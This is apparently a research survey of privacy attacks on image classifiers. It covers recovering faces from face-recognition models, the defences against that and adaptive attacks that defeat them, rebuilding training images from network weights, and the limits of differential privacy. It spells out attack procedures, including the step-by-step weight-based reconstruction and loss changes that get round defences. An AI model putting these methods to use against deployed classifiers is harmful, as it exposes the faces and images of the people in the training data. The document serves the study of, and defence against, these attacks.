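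| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy | HSIC, from early to late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 16.0% | 71.6, 72.3, 72.3, 73.6 |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| BiDO, retuned | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

The two strongest defences left HSIC almost unchanged, and BiDO slightly raised it. After retuning, BiDO lowered HSIC at three of the four depths, but the attack worked about as well as before.

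So a defence can work without lowering HSIC. The evidence that lowering HSIC never helps is weaker, because the retuned classifier's HSIC stayed high at the last depth, nearest the confidences. MID lowered HSIC there from 72.7 to 62.0, and attack accuracy against it was 39%.

### Faces with random names

Torp and colleagues next made a classifier memorise as much as possible by shuffling the names on the training photographs, so that each class became a random mix of people. The classifier still learned the assigned names of 99.6% of the training photographs. Since nothing about a face predicted its name, it could do this only by memorising individual photographs, and it was right on only 0.1% of new ones.

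The attack recovered almost nothing from the classifier trained with incorrect names. Attack accuracy is meaningless when a class is a mix of people, so Torp and colleagues measured the FaceNet distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph in its class. The average was 1.25, against 0.77 for the same design trained with correct names. In the earlier Plug and Play experiments, the poor likenesses from a generator trained on art portraits averaged 0.98.

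The linear classifier worked by hand suggests why. After one training step, each class's weight image was the class average minus the average of all the training images. If names are assigned to photographs at random, every class average is nearly the same blurred face, so the subtraction leaves little except traces of individual photographs.

This doesn't rule out recovering the memorised photographs. A classifier that recognises each photograph separately may give high confidence only to images very close to one of them, and a search that starts from random generated faces could easily miss those images.

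### Faces with 97% of the pixels missing

Torp and colleagues then went the other way and hid most of each photograph from the classifier.

1. They placed a layer in front of a classifier that multiplied each pixel by a weight, and penalised those weights during training until most of them were zero.
2. They kept the list of surviving pixels, which was the same for every photograph, and threw the classifier away.
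3. They blanked all the other pixels in the training photographs and trained a new classifier on what was left.

Only 2.2% of the pixels remained, or about 1,100 of 50,176. The new classifier was 91.0% accurate. The attack reached 59% on this classifier, compared with 88% on one trained on whole photographs.

Less accurate classifiers are usually harder to attack, so Torp and colleagues also stopped training an ordinary classifier early, at 91.7% accuracy. The attack on that classifier reached 63%. Deleting nearly all the pixels therefore protected the faces barely more than an equal loss of accuracy would have. With IF-GMI, a stronger attack, the figures were 86% and 89%.

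About 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail, are enough to show the shape of a face, its colouring and its hair. The classifier learned to link such features to a name, and the generator filled in the rest with details that usually go with them, so the attack did not recover the deleted pixels.

Some mathematical privacy guarantees don't account for this possibility. They limit how precisely an attacker can estimate a hidden pixel with an unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates average out to the true value, whatever that value is. The deleted pixels have no influence on the classifier, so no unbiased method can estimate them and the guarantee looks perfect. But a generator is biased towards ordinary faces, and guessing that a missing cheek pixel looks like the rest of the cheek is usually right.

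### Why memorising is neither needed nor enough

These results are consistent with the attack recovering visible features shared by the photographs of a class. The classes with deleted pixels still had such features, but randomly labelled classes have none, however well the classifier memorises their photographs.

This reading also fits the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, where reconstructions often looked most like the original when a person had only one training photograph, in which case learning the class is the same as memorising the photograph.

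Torp and colleagues suspected that some defences work on correctly named photographs because they unintentionally moved classifiers from robust towards non-robust features. To check, they measured robust accuracy under very small changes, since every classifier scored zero at the usual limit of 0.031. With changes of at most 0.0005 per pixel, the ordinary ResNet-152 for FaceScrub kept 90% accuracy and the one trained with TL-DMI kept none.

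(An ordinary image file can't store a change that small. One brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004. The test measures what a classifier relies on and is not a practical attack.)

A formula using accuracy and robust accuracy predicted attack accuracy with a typical error of about 4 percentage points across 18 classifiers, each trained normally or with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. The fit is close, but the formula had five adjustable parameters for 18 classifiers, and a correlation doesn't show which property causes the other.

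### Training a classifier towards non-robust features

Torp and colleagues therefore changed the feature type on purpose. Their method, anti-adversarial training, repeats these steps:

1. Take a training photograph of one person and choose another person at random.
2. Search for a tiny change to the photograph that makes the current classifier favour the other person. For the main classifier, the limit was 0.00015 per pixel.
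3. Adjust the weights to lower the ordinary loss on the original photograph, plus λ times the loss on the changed photograph labelled with the other person's name.

In the beard example, the changed photograph still shows the beard but is labelled with the name of the person without one. Only the faint pattern matches that label, so this part of the loss rewards the classifier for relying on the faint pattern and penalises it for relying on the beard. The ordinary loss keeps the classifier accurate on real photographs.

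They trained ten classifiers and gave this treatment to five of them, chosen at random. Average attack accuracy was 84% for the untreated classifiers and 6.5% for the treated ones. The treated classifier in their main comparison was 93.9% accurate on new photographs, against 95.8% for an ordinary one, but changing each pixel by no more than 0.00001, about 1/400 of a brightness step, cut its accuracy to 12%.

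Each group had only five classifiers, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. Small values of λ were also enough, since classifiers trained with λ between 0.01 and 0.15 all had attack accuracies between 5% and 10%.

A classifier that is 94% accurate can still reveal little to a real attacker. *The Secret Revealer* proves that a classifier with more predictive power gives an ideal attacker a better guess at what the target looks like, and an accurate non-robust classifier probably still has a lot of predictive power. But a real attacker searches through a generator, which can't freely produce faint patterns, and even if it could, people would not recognise anyone by them.

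### The same classifiers under a changed attack

Three months later, the same group tested whether the defences had worked only because the attack was badly set up for them. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the classifiers and the generator but made the Plug and Play attack's initial step size ten times larger and replaced its Poincaré loss.

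One replacement was ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence. The other used the same idea as NegLS. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p − q, where p is the target's current confidence and q is the confidence the search aims for. Normally q is 1, so at p = 0.9999 the slope is only −0.0001 and the search nearly stops. Smith and colleagues set q to about 1.05, which is higher than any possible confidence. The slope at p = 0.9999 is then about −0.05, roughly 500 times steeper, so the search keeps moving.

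The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub.

| Training | Default attack | Best of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS had looked like one of the best defences, but the NegLS paper tested a larger step size and a different loss against it only separately. Trap-MID did even worse than NegLS, leaking more under the changed attacks than an undefended classifier leaks under the default attack.

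Taking the best of three attacks can only raise the score, and a real attacker has no evaluator to identify the best one. That matters little here, because the attack with q = 1.05 alone beat the default on 25 of the 26 ResNet-152 classifiers across FaceScrub and CelebA. The exception was the anti-adversarial classifier for FaceScrub.

But the gains depend on the attack and the data. On CelebA, attack accuracy for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, accuracy rose from 9% to 53% for NegLS but fell for most of the other classifiers, including from 98% to 91% for the undefended one. They chose the tenfold step in advance and did not search for a better one.

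Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients of several classifiers during the attack. Those of the NegLS classifier visibly traced eyes, a nose and a mouth, although the reconstructions had failed. The classifier still held information about the face, but the default search made poor use of it.

### A second evaluator for the same pictures

An evaluator trained in the ordinary way also uses non-robust features, so it accepts some poor likenesses and may reject good ones. Smith and colleagues trained a second evaluator adversarially and had it score the same pictures. Its accuracy on new FaceScrub photographs was 93.3%, against 96.9% for the ordinary evaluator. The table also gives the pictures' average FaceNet distance to the nearest training photograph of the target.

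| Training | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | Face distance, default attack | Smallest face distance, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.23 | 1.23 |

For the classifier with the strongest adversarial training, the new evaluator raised the score from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same pictures. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluator understates leakage from classifiers that rely on visible features. But the new evaluator also nearly halved the ordinary classifier's score, which suggests that the usual one overstates leakage there, as Ho and colleagues found when they checked it against Gemini.

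Neither evaluator is neutral. An adversarially trained evaluator may give higher scores to pictures from adversarially trained classifiers because the two learned similar features. FaceNet gives a different ranking. With the best attack on each classifier, the ordinary classifier's pictures were closest to the real person, and those from the strongest adversarial training were further away. These results don't settle whether adversarial training makes a face classifier leak more than ordinary training does, and Smith and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pictures. The anti-adversarial classifier leaked very little by all of these measures.

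### How well robustness predicts leakage

If non-robust features protect a classifier, its robust accuracy should predict how much it leaks. The July formula did badly on classifiers it had not been fitted to. Its fit, where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.95 to 0.32 on 32 classifiers trained with other defences, adversarial training or Mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs.

Smith and colleagues then fitted the formula again to 16 classifiers of the original kinds, and tested it on the other 32.

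| Attack | Evaluator | Fit on the other 32 classifiers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ordinary | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Best of three | Ordinary | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Default | Adversarially trained | 0.70 | 16 points |
| Best of three | Adversarially trained | 0.74 | 16 points |

Much of the first improvement, from 0.32 to 0.60, came from refitting on new classifiers, before any change to the attack or the evaluator, and the other changes helped further. The link between robustness and leakage therefore extends beyond the defences where Torp and colleagues first saw it, but it is looser than their original result suggested. The details of the formula are also unstable. In July, higher accuracy under the smallest changes went with more leakage, but in all four new fits it went with less, after adjusting for the other measurements.

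Smith and colleagues offer an explanation for why robustness matters to an attack through a generator. It uses the alignment score of Peng and colleagues, which measures how much of the classifier's gradient a generator can follow. The ordinary FaceScrub classifier scored 0.14, the two adversarially trained ones about 0.4, and the anti-adversarial one 0.02. This fits the idea that robust classifiers point the search towards visible changes. But the score barely predicted leakage on the 32 other classifiers, with a fit of 0.09. Trap-MID scored only 0.01 under the default attack, yet a changed attack recovered 87% of its faces.

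### Defences that mislead the search

Some defences interfere with the search openly. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *CALoR*, noticed that an attacker aims for a confidence of 1, while the real photographs usually get slightly less. Their defence widens that gap. After ordinary training, it continues with the loss

a × p^b × log p

where p is the confidence in the correct class and a and b are positive constants. This loss is lowest at p = exp(−1/b), which is about 0.90 for b = 10. Real photographs then settle near 0.90, and a search for 1 heads somewhere else.

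The defence also compresses the features before the last layer into a short list of numbers and passes them through tanh, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, to make the gradients vanish. The slope of tanh at an input of 3 is about 0.01. An attacker with the weights can see both measures and could aim for 0.90, so the results against standard attacks may overstate the protection.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a different group, showed that other defences also mislead the search, though less openly. They gave classifiers photographs of people who were in none of the classes and recorded the highest confidence assigned to any class for each photograph. The average was 0.42 for an ordinary classifier, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for NegLS. They call this false certainty. A search through a generator starts from strangers' faces, and if the classifier already identifies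 a stranger as the target with high confidence, the search has little room to improve the match.

Eight versions of each defence were trained to similar accuracy. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident when classifying people outside the training set were also harder to attack, with correlations between confidence and attack success of −0.91 to −0.96.

To test whether the confidence itself mattered, they divided all of a classifier's logits by a constant called the temperature. This changes the classifier's confidence but not which class ranks first. With two classes whose logits are 10 apart, the confidence is 0.99995 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 10. Raising the temperature on a defended classifier from 4 to 35 lowered its average confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Lowering the temperature on an ordinary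 classifier cut attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

An attacker with the weights can do the same division, so this protection is easy to undo. Rounding the confidences in 2015 also hid information without removing it, but only from attackers without the weights.

Zhang and colleagues kept the Plug and Play attack's Poincaré loss, which divides the logits by their total size, so the temperature cancels out of it. The temperature may therefore have affected the recovery only where the attack uses confidences to choose its starting codes and final pictures. Those choices are close to arbitrary when nearly every stranger scores close to 1.

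Overconfidence also makes a face classifier worse at telling strangers from the people it was trained to recognize. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of those people, the ordinary classifier also accepts 19% of strangers, and the NegLS classifier accepts 98%.

### Mixup and an independent check

Zhang and colleagues propose Mixup as a defence without this drawback. It trains the classifier on blends such as 60% of one photograph and 40% of another, with the label split in the same proportion. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, it cut attack accuracy from 86% to 11%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 96.4% to 94.6%. Average confidence on strangers fell to 0.27. Softening the labels without blending the photographs gave no protection, so the protection must depend on the blending.

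Mixup also kept 76% robust accuracy under changes of 0.0005, compared with zero for anti-adversarial training. If Mixup's protection is real, a classifier can resist inversion without becoming nearly as fragile.

In the October experiments, Smith and colleagues also tested Mixup, and attack accuracy on their FaceScrub classifier was 49% under the default attack and 91% under the best of the three. They used a milder version, in which most blends consist almost entirely of one photograph, while many of Zhang and colleagues' blends are close to half and half. But Zhang and colleagues tested theirs only against attacks with default settings, so the stronger Mixup may have made the search fail without removing the faces from the classifier.

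Their study also contains a partial replication of the main July result, with anti-adversarial classifiers that they trained themselves.

| Photographs | Network | Attack accuracy, ordinary | Attack accuracy, anti-adversarial | Accuracy on new photographs, ordinary and anti-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 85.9% | 20.7% | 96.4%, 92.1% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | 90.1% | 25.8% | 97.1%, 92.4% |
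| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 73.3% | 33.6% | 91.8%, 84.3% |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | 65.1% | 56.4% | 89.9%, 81.7% |

The effect goes in the same direction as in the original experiment, but it is smaller everywhere and nearly absent in the last row. Each classifier lost between four and eight points of accuracy, which would make it somewhat harder to attack anyway. In the last row, the classifier kept most of its accuracy under changes of 0.00001, so the training may not have moved it far enough towards non-robust features. That can't be the whole explanation, because an anti-adversarial DenseNet-169 for FaceScrub in the October study also kept 74% accuracy under such changes, and the default attack on it reached only 6%.

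Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with random names and deleted pixels, and the October retest, which reused many of the July classifiers, did not include them either. Those results still come only from Torp and colleagues.

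## Individual training images recovered from a network's weights

The attacks on face classifiers used the classifier's outputs to guide a search, and they returned pictures typical of a class. Haim and colleagues used the weights of a small network instead. They treated the weights as the result of a sum over the network's training images, and searched for images that would give the same weights. From networks trained on a few hundred images, they recovered dozens of recognisable individual pictures.

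### An equation that links weights to images

The method began with networks that sort images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using a single output. Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and Φ(θ; x) for its output on image x. The network predicts class +1 if the output is positive. After enough training, the weights approximately satisfy what Haim and colleagues call the stationarity condition:

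θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(θ; x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

- xᵢ is the i-th training image and yᵢ is its label.
- ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the output on image i rises as that weight rises.
- λᵢ is how much image i counts. It is never negative, and it is zero unless the image is on the margin, meaning that yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is the lowest in the training set.

For a linear classifier without a bias, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the pixel that weight multiplies, so ∇Φ is the image itself. The condition then gives the maximum-margin weights, which are a weighted sum of the support vectors.

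In a deeper network, each training step also adds multiples of the slopes at the training images, but the slopes change as the weights change. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved that the final weights are still a sum of multiples of the final slopes, up to an overall scale, in the limit of endless training with infinitely small steps. The proof requires that the network classify every training image correctly at some point and that it be homogeneous, which means that doubling all the weights multiplies the output by the same factor for every image. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no shortcuts between layers and no biases after the first layer.

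### How hidden units separate the images

A linear classifier gives the attacker only one such sum, which can't be taken apart into images. Hidden units give the attacker many. In a network with one hidden layer, unit j has a weight for each pixel, wⱼ, and an output weight, vⱼ. It is active for an image if wⱼ·x is above zero. The slope of the output with respect to wⱼ is vⱼx when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so for each unit the condition becomes

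wⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the images that activate unit j)

Take the two-pixel car images again, and add a second class of images without a car, in which both pixels are equally bright. Both class averages are plain grey, and no linear classifier can separate the classes. A network with four hidden units can:

| Unit | Weights | Output weight | Only image that activates it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
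| 1 | (1, −1) | 1.41 | White car on dark road (0.4, −0.4) | 1.13 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | Dark car on snow (−0.4, 0.4) | 1.13 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1.41 | Empty snow (0.4, 0.4) | −1.13 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | Empty dark road (−0.4, −0.4) | −1.13 |

These weights satisfy the condition exactly, with λ = 1.77 for every image. For example, for unit 1, 1.41 × 1.77 × (0.4, −0.4) is (1, −1). Each unit's weights are therefore a copy of one training image, except for its contrast. The weights don't determine the contrast because a brighter image with a smaller λ would give the same weights. First-layer biases can determine it, because the condition for a bias contains λ but no pixels.

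Units in a real network respond to many images. Each unit's weights are a sum over its own group of images, and these groups overlap. If two units respond to the same images except for one, their weights, each divided by its output weight, differ by a multiple of that image. The attacker doesn't know which images activate which units, so they must solve all the equations together.

Haim and colleagues' main network for CIFAR-10 images had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about 4.07 million weights. Each weight gives one equation, and the pixels and λ values of 500 training images make up 1.54 million unknowns. A linear classifier would give only 3,073 equations for the same unknowns.

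### Solving for the images

The attack needs the weights and a rough upper limit on the number of training images.

1. Create at least twice as many candidate images as there might be training images, and label half of them +1 and half −1.
2. Fill each candidate with random noise and give it a random λ between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the sum on the right of the stationarity condition from the candidates, and measure its squared distance from the real weights.
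4. Add a penalty for any negative λ and another for pixels outside the valid range.
5. Use gradient descent to change the pixels and the λ values so that the total falls, for 100,000 steps.

Extra candidates do no harm, because they can end with a λ of zero or duplicate others. Haim and colleagues smoothed the slope of ReLU during the search because it jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else. They ran the attack 100 times on each network with different settings. Each run took about half an hour, and together the runs produced 100,000 candidates for a network trained on 500 images.

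### Averages and individual images from the same network

Haim and colleagues trained one network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and another to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each trained on 500 images for a million passes, until its loss was below one millionth. On new images, the first was 77.6% accurate and the second 88.0%. For each network, the paper shows the 45 best recoveries beside the closest training images. The recoveries were slightly noisy, but most people could match them to the originals by eye.

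Haim and colleagues also ran ordinary model inversion on these networks, producing 40,000 images per network from different starting points and settings. Most of the images converged to similar, blurry pictures, which the researchers think are probably the class averages. The weight-based attack used no generator or example images, only the range of valid pixel values, so the details it recovered must have come from the network. The blur in the inverted images therefore didn't come from a lack of detail in the weights.

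This calculation is needed to see the individual images in the weights. When the researchers displayed the first-layer weights of all 1,000 units as pictures, at most three or four resembled a training image.

However, Haim and colleagues found the best recoveries by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker doesn't have. Their results show that the information was in the weights, but not that an attacker could recognise it among 100,000 candidates. They also recovered only images on or near the margin, as the theory predicts, and recovery got harder as they increased the training set from 50 images to 1,000.

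The attack still worked on networks that didn't meet some of the theory's requirements, including one with biases in every hidden layer, one trained with small batches, and ones trained for 10,000 passes instead of a million. The starting weights mattered more. Haim and colleagues started the first layer's weights extremely close to zero, and the recoveries were clearly worse with standard starting weights.

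### More classes and ordinary starting weights

In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes by replacing the single output with the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They counted a recovery as good if its SSIM with a training image was above 0.4.

| Classes | Training images per class | Accuracy on new images | Good recoveries out of 500 |
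|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 77% | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 32% | 101 |

The researchers attribute the increase to more images lying near a boundary when there are more classes. But the ten-class network was a poor classifier, so the 101 images recovered from it are weak evidence about classifiers people would use.

They also removed the need for special starting weights by training with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Training then minimises the sum of the losses plus (c/2)‖θ‖², where c sets the strength of the penalty. When training has settled, the slope of this total is zero, so

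θ = −(1/c) × (sum over the training images of ℓ′ᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ))

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on image i with respect to the network's output. The equation has the same form as the stationarity condition, but it also holds for other losses and doesn't require training indefinitely. Images with the steepest loss contribute most to the equation. With weight decay during training, the attack also worked on a small convolutional network, where the 2022 version had failed.

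The attack still worked best on wide networks trained on few images. It recovered all ten training images from two-class networks once the hidden layers had more than about ten units. With 500 images, it recovered at most 8%, even with 1,000 units per layer. In the largest test, with 10,000 units per layer and 5,000 images, it recovered some images at lower quality. None of these networks had shortcuts between layers, and none was trained on randomly altered copies of its images, as most modern classifiers are.

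### Small classifiers on top of large networks

A common way to build a classifier from few images is to pass them through a large public network and train a small classifier on the resulting features. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They trained each one on 100 photographs of food or of plants and animals. Each had one hidden layer of 500 units that received 768 features per photograph, and most were over 95% accurate on new photographs.

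The attack first recovers the features from the small classifier's weights, then searches for an image that produces those features in the public network. Many results closely resembled particular training photographs, while others shared only the subject. Part of the inaccuracy came from the second step, since even a search using a photograph's true features did not always produce a faithful copy.

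Oz and colleagues also found a way to choose among the candidates without using the training set. Good candidates from different runs tended to cluster together, so the researchers grouped 25,000 candidates and inverted only the averages of the 45 largest groups. Many of the resulting pictures resembled training photographs.

The attack struggled when the small classifier was linear. Oz and colleagues think this may be because a linear classifier has few weights. With 768 features and two classes, it gives 769 equations for the 76,900 unknowns of 100 photographs.

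### Poor results on a deep face classifier

In their benchmark, Wen and colleagues tried the 2022 attack on VGG16, a deep convolutional network, trained to recognise 1,000 people in CelebA.

| Training photographs | SSIM | FID | Coverage by squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 328 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.043 | 316 | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.047 | 315 | 0.6% |

These SSIM scores are far below the 0.4 that Buzaglo and colleagues required, and the FID is more than twice that of the generator attacks. The attack scored badly even with one photograph per person, where the classifier memorised its images most strongly.

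The classifier differed from the 2022 networks in depth, design and number of classes, so the failure doesn't contradict the earlier successes or show that the classifier stored no individual photographs. But it does show that results on small networks may not carry over to ordinary face classifiers.

### Different image sets that fit the same weights

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can satisfy the stationarity condition for infinitely many sets of images. If two training images have the same label and activate the same hidden units, every unit's sum contains both or neither, so the condition still holds when the attacker replaces them with a weighted average.

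One image can also be split into two. In the two-pixel network, the white car (0.4, −0.4) could be replaced by (0.5, −0.5) and (0.3, −0.3), each with half the original λ. Refael and colleagues showed that some of the alternative sets are arbitrarily far from the real one when the training images don't span every direction in pixel space, which is always the case with fewer images than pixels.

The farthest alternatives have impossible pixel values, so knowing the valid range rules them out. To test how much this knowledge mattered, Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR images before training and ran the attack without supplying that constant. With a shift of 0.5, the recoveries captured only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed entirely. The results looked like averages of several training images. The researchers suggest a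 secret shift as a defence, but concede that an attacker might work it out from the network.

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, had already found this ambiguity in experiments. They searched for images that would reproduce a classifier's weights if a network were trained on them. When the search started from CIFAR-10 photographs that were not in the classifier's training set, it returned nearly the same photographs.

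| Starting images | Result | Squared distance from the real weights, linear | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| Real training images | Training images, or close to them | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | The same other photographs | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

Noise reproduced the weights better than the real training images did. The method of Buzaglo and colleagues behaved similarly. When Runkel and colleagues started that method from photographs the network had never seen, it mostly returned those photographs, along with one real training image. They conclude that an attacker can't tell whether a realistic recovered image was in the training set.

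That conclusion is strongest for attackers who start from realistic photographs. Haim and colleagues started from noise, so any details of particular training images in their candidates could not have come from the starting point. The clustering by Oz and colleagues also gives an attacker some evidence about which candidates to trust, though it can't prove that any one of them is genuine.

Candidate images can get worse even as they fit the weights better. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the 2022 attack on a network trained on 500 images. The error in the equation kept falling, but the candidates first moved closer to the training images and then away from them. Splitting a candidate in two whenever that would lower the error improved many of the recoveries.

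They also proved when the condition determines the images, for networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their weighted sum to a fixed power. With a power of 1, the network is linear and the condition fixes only the weighted sum of the images. With a power of 2, it fixes only a table of how pairs of pixels vary together. With a power of 3 or more, it almost always fixes every image on the margin, provided that the images are independent and have equal length as vectors, and that the network is wide enough. For a power of 3 and CIFAR-10 images, the network needs at least 4.7 million hidden units, so the proof doesn't explain the recoveries from networks with 1,000.

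If an attacker also knows a network's starting weights, the change in the weights during training can be enough to recover all the training images approximately. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* that this works with high probability if the network is wide enough. The proof covers networks in which only the last layer is trained and the activation functions are smooth, like the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. An attacker might know the starting weights if the owner began from a public network.

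### One image per class

*Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't rely on the stationarity condition. The attacker trains many classifiers on small sets of similar images, then trains a second network to produce a training image from a classifier's weights. This resembles the inversion networks that work from confidences. The attacker has to know how the owner trained the classifier, how many images it used and what kind they were, but the classifier doesn't have to be trained for unusually long.

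Maciazek and Allison also measured how often a recovered image would match a training image by luck. An attack could ignore the weights and always return the same ordinary picture. If that picture were close enough to 5% of all images to count as a match, it would match at least one of ten training images 40% of the time, and at least one of 40 training images 87% of the time. They therefore compared each recovery with images that had not been in the training set, and set the threshold so that only 1% of recoveries matched by luck.

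| Images | Recovered, 10 training images | Recovered, 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers had ten balanced classes, so ten training images meant one per class and 40 meant four. Training also changed only a new output layer, which is a linear classifier on features. One would expect the sharp drop if each class's weights are a sum that the attacker can't separate into its terms.

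### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single image can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image, and let S be any collection of possible trained networks. A training method is differentially private with budget ε if, for every such D, D′ and S,

probability of a network in S after training on D ≤ exp(ε) × probability of a network in S after training on D′

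DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, limits the size of each image's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. Its guarantee is slightly weaker than pure differential privacy because it adds a very small constant to the right-hand side of the defining inequality.

The limit applies to any attack on the weights, including one by an attacker who knows every other training image. Suppose an attack would produce a close match to your photograph 1% of the time if the classifier had never trained on it. With ε = 1, the attack can succeed at most 2.7% of the time if the photograph is in the training set. With ε = 5, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee provides no protection in this case, although the noise may still stop real attacks.

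The guarantee doesn't hide what many images of a class have in common. If a class has 5,000 images and pixel values range from −0.5 to 0.5, replacing one image changes any given pixel of the class average by at most 0.0002. Adding random noise with an average size of 0.002 is enough for ε = 0.1 on that pixel, and it barely changes the average. An attacker could still recover the class average without violating the guarantee.

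With only seven images in the class, replacing one can change the pixel's average by 0.14. The same guarantee would then need noise with an average size of 1.4, more than the range from black to white. If all seven images show the same person, their privacy budgets add up, so ε = 1 for each photograph becomes ε = 7 for that person's face, and the factor exp(ε) rises from 2.7 to about 1,100.

Maciazek and Allison found that, with small training sets, adding enough noise to stop their attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. They expect much less noise to disrupt attacks based on the stationarity condition, because those attacks work only if training settles close to a solution.
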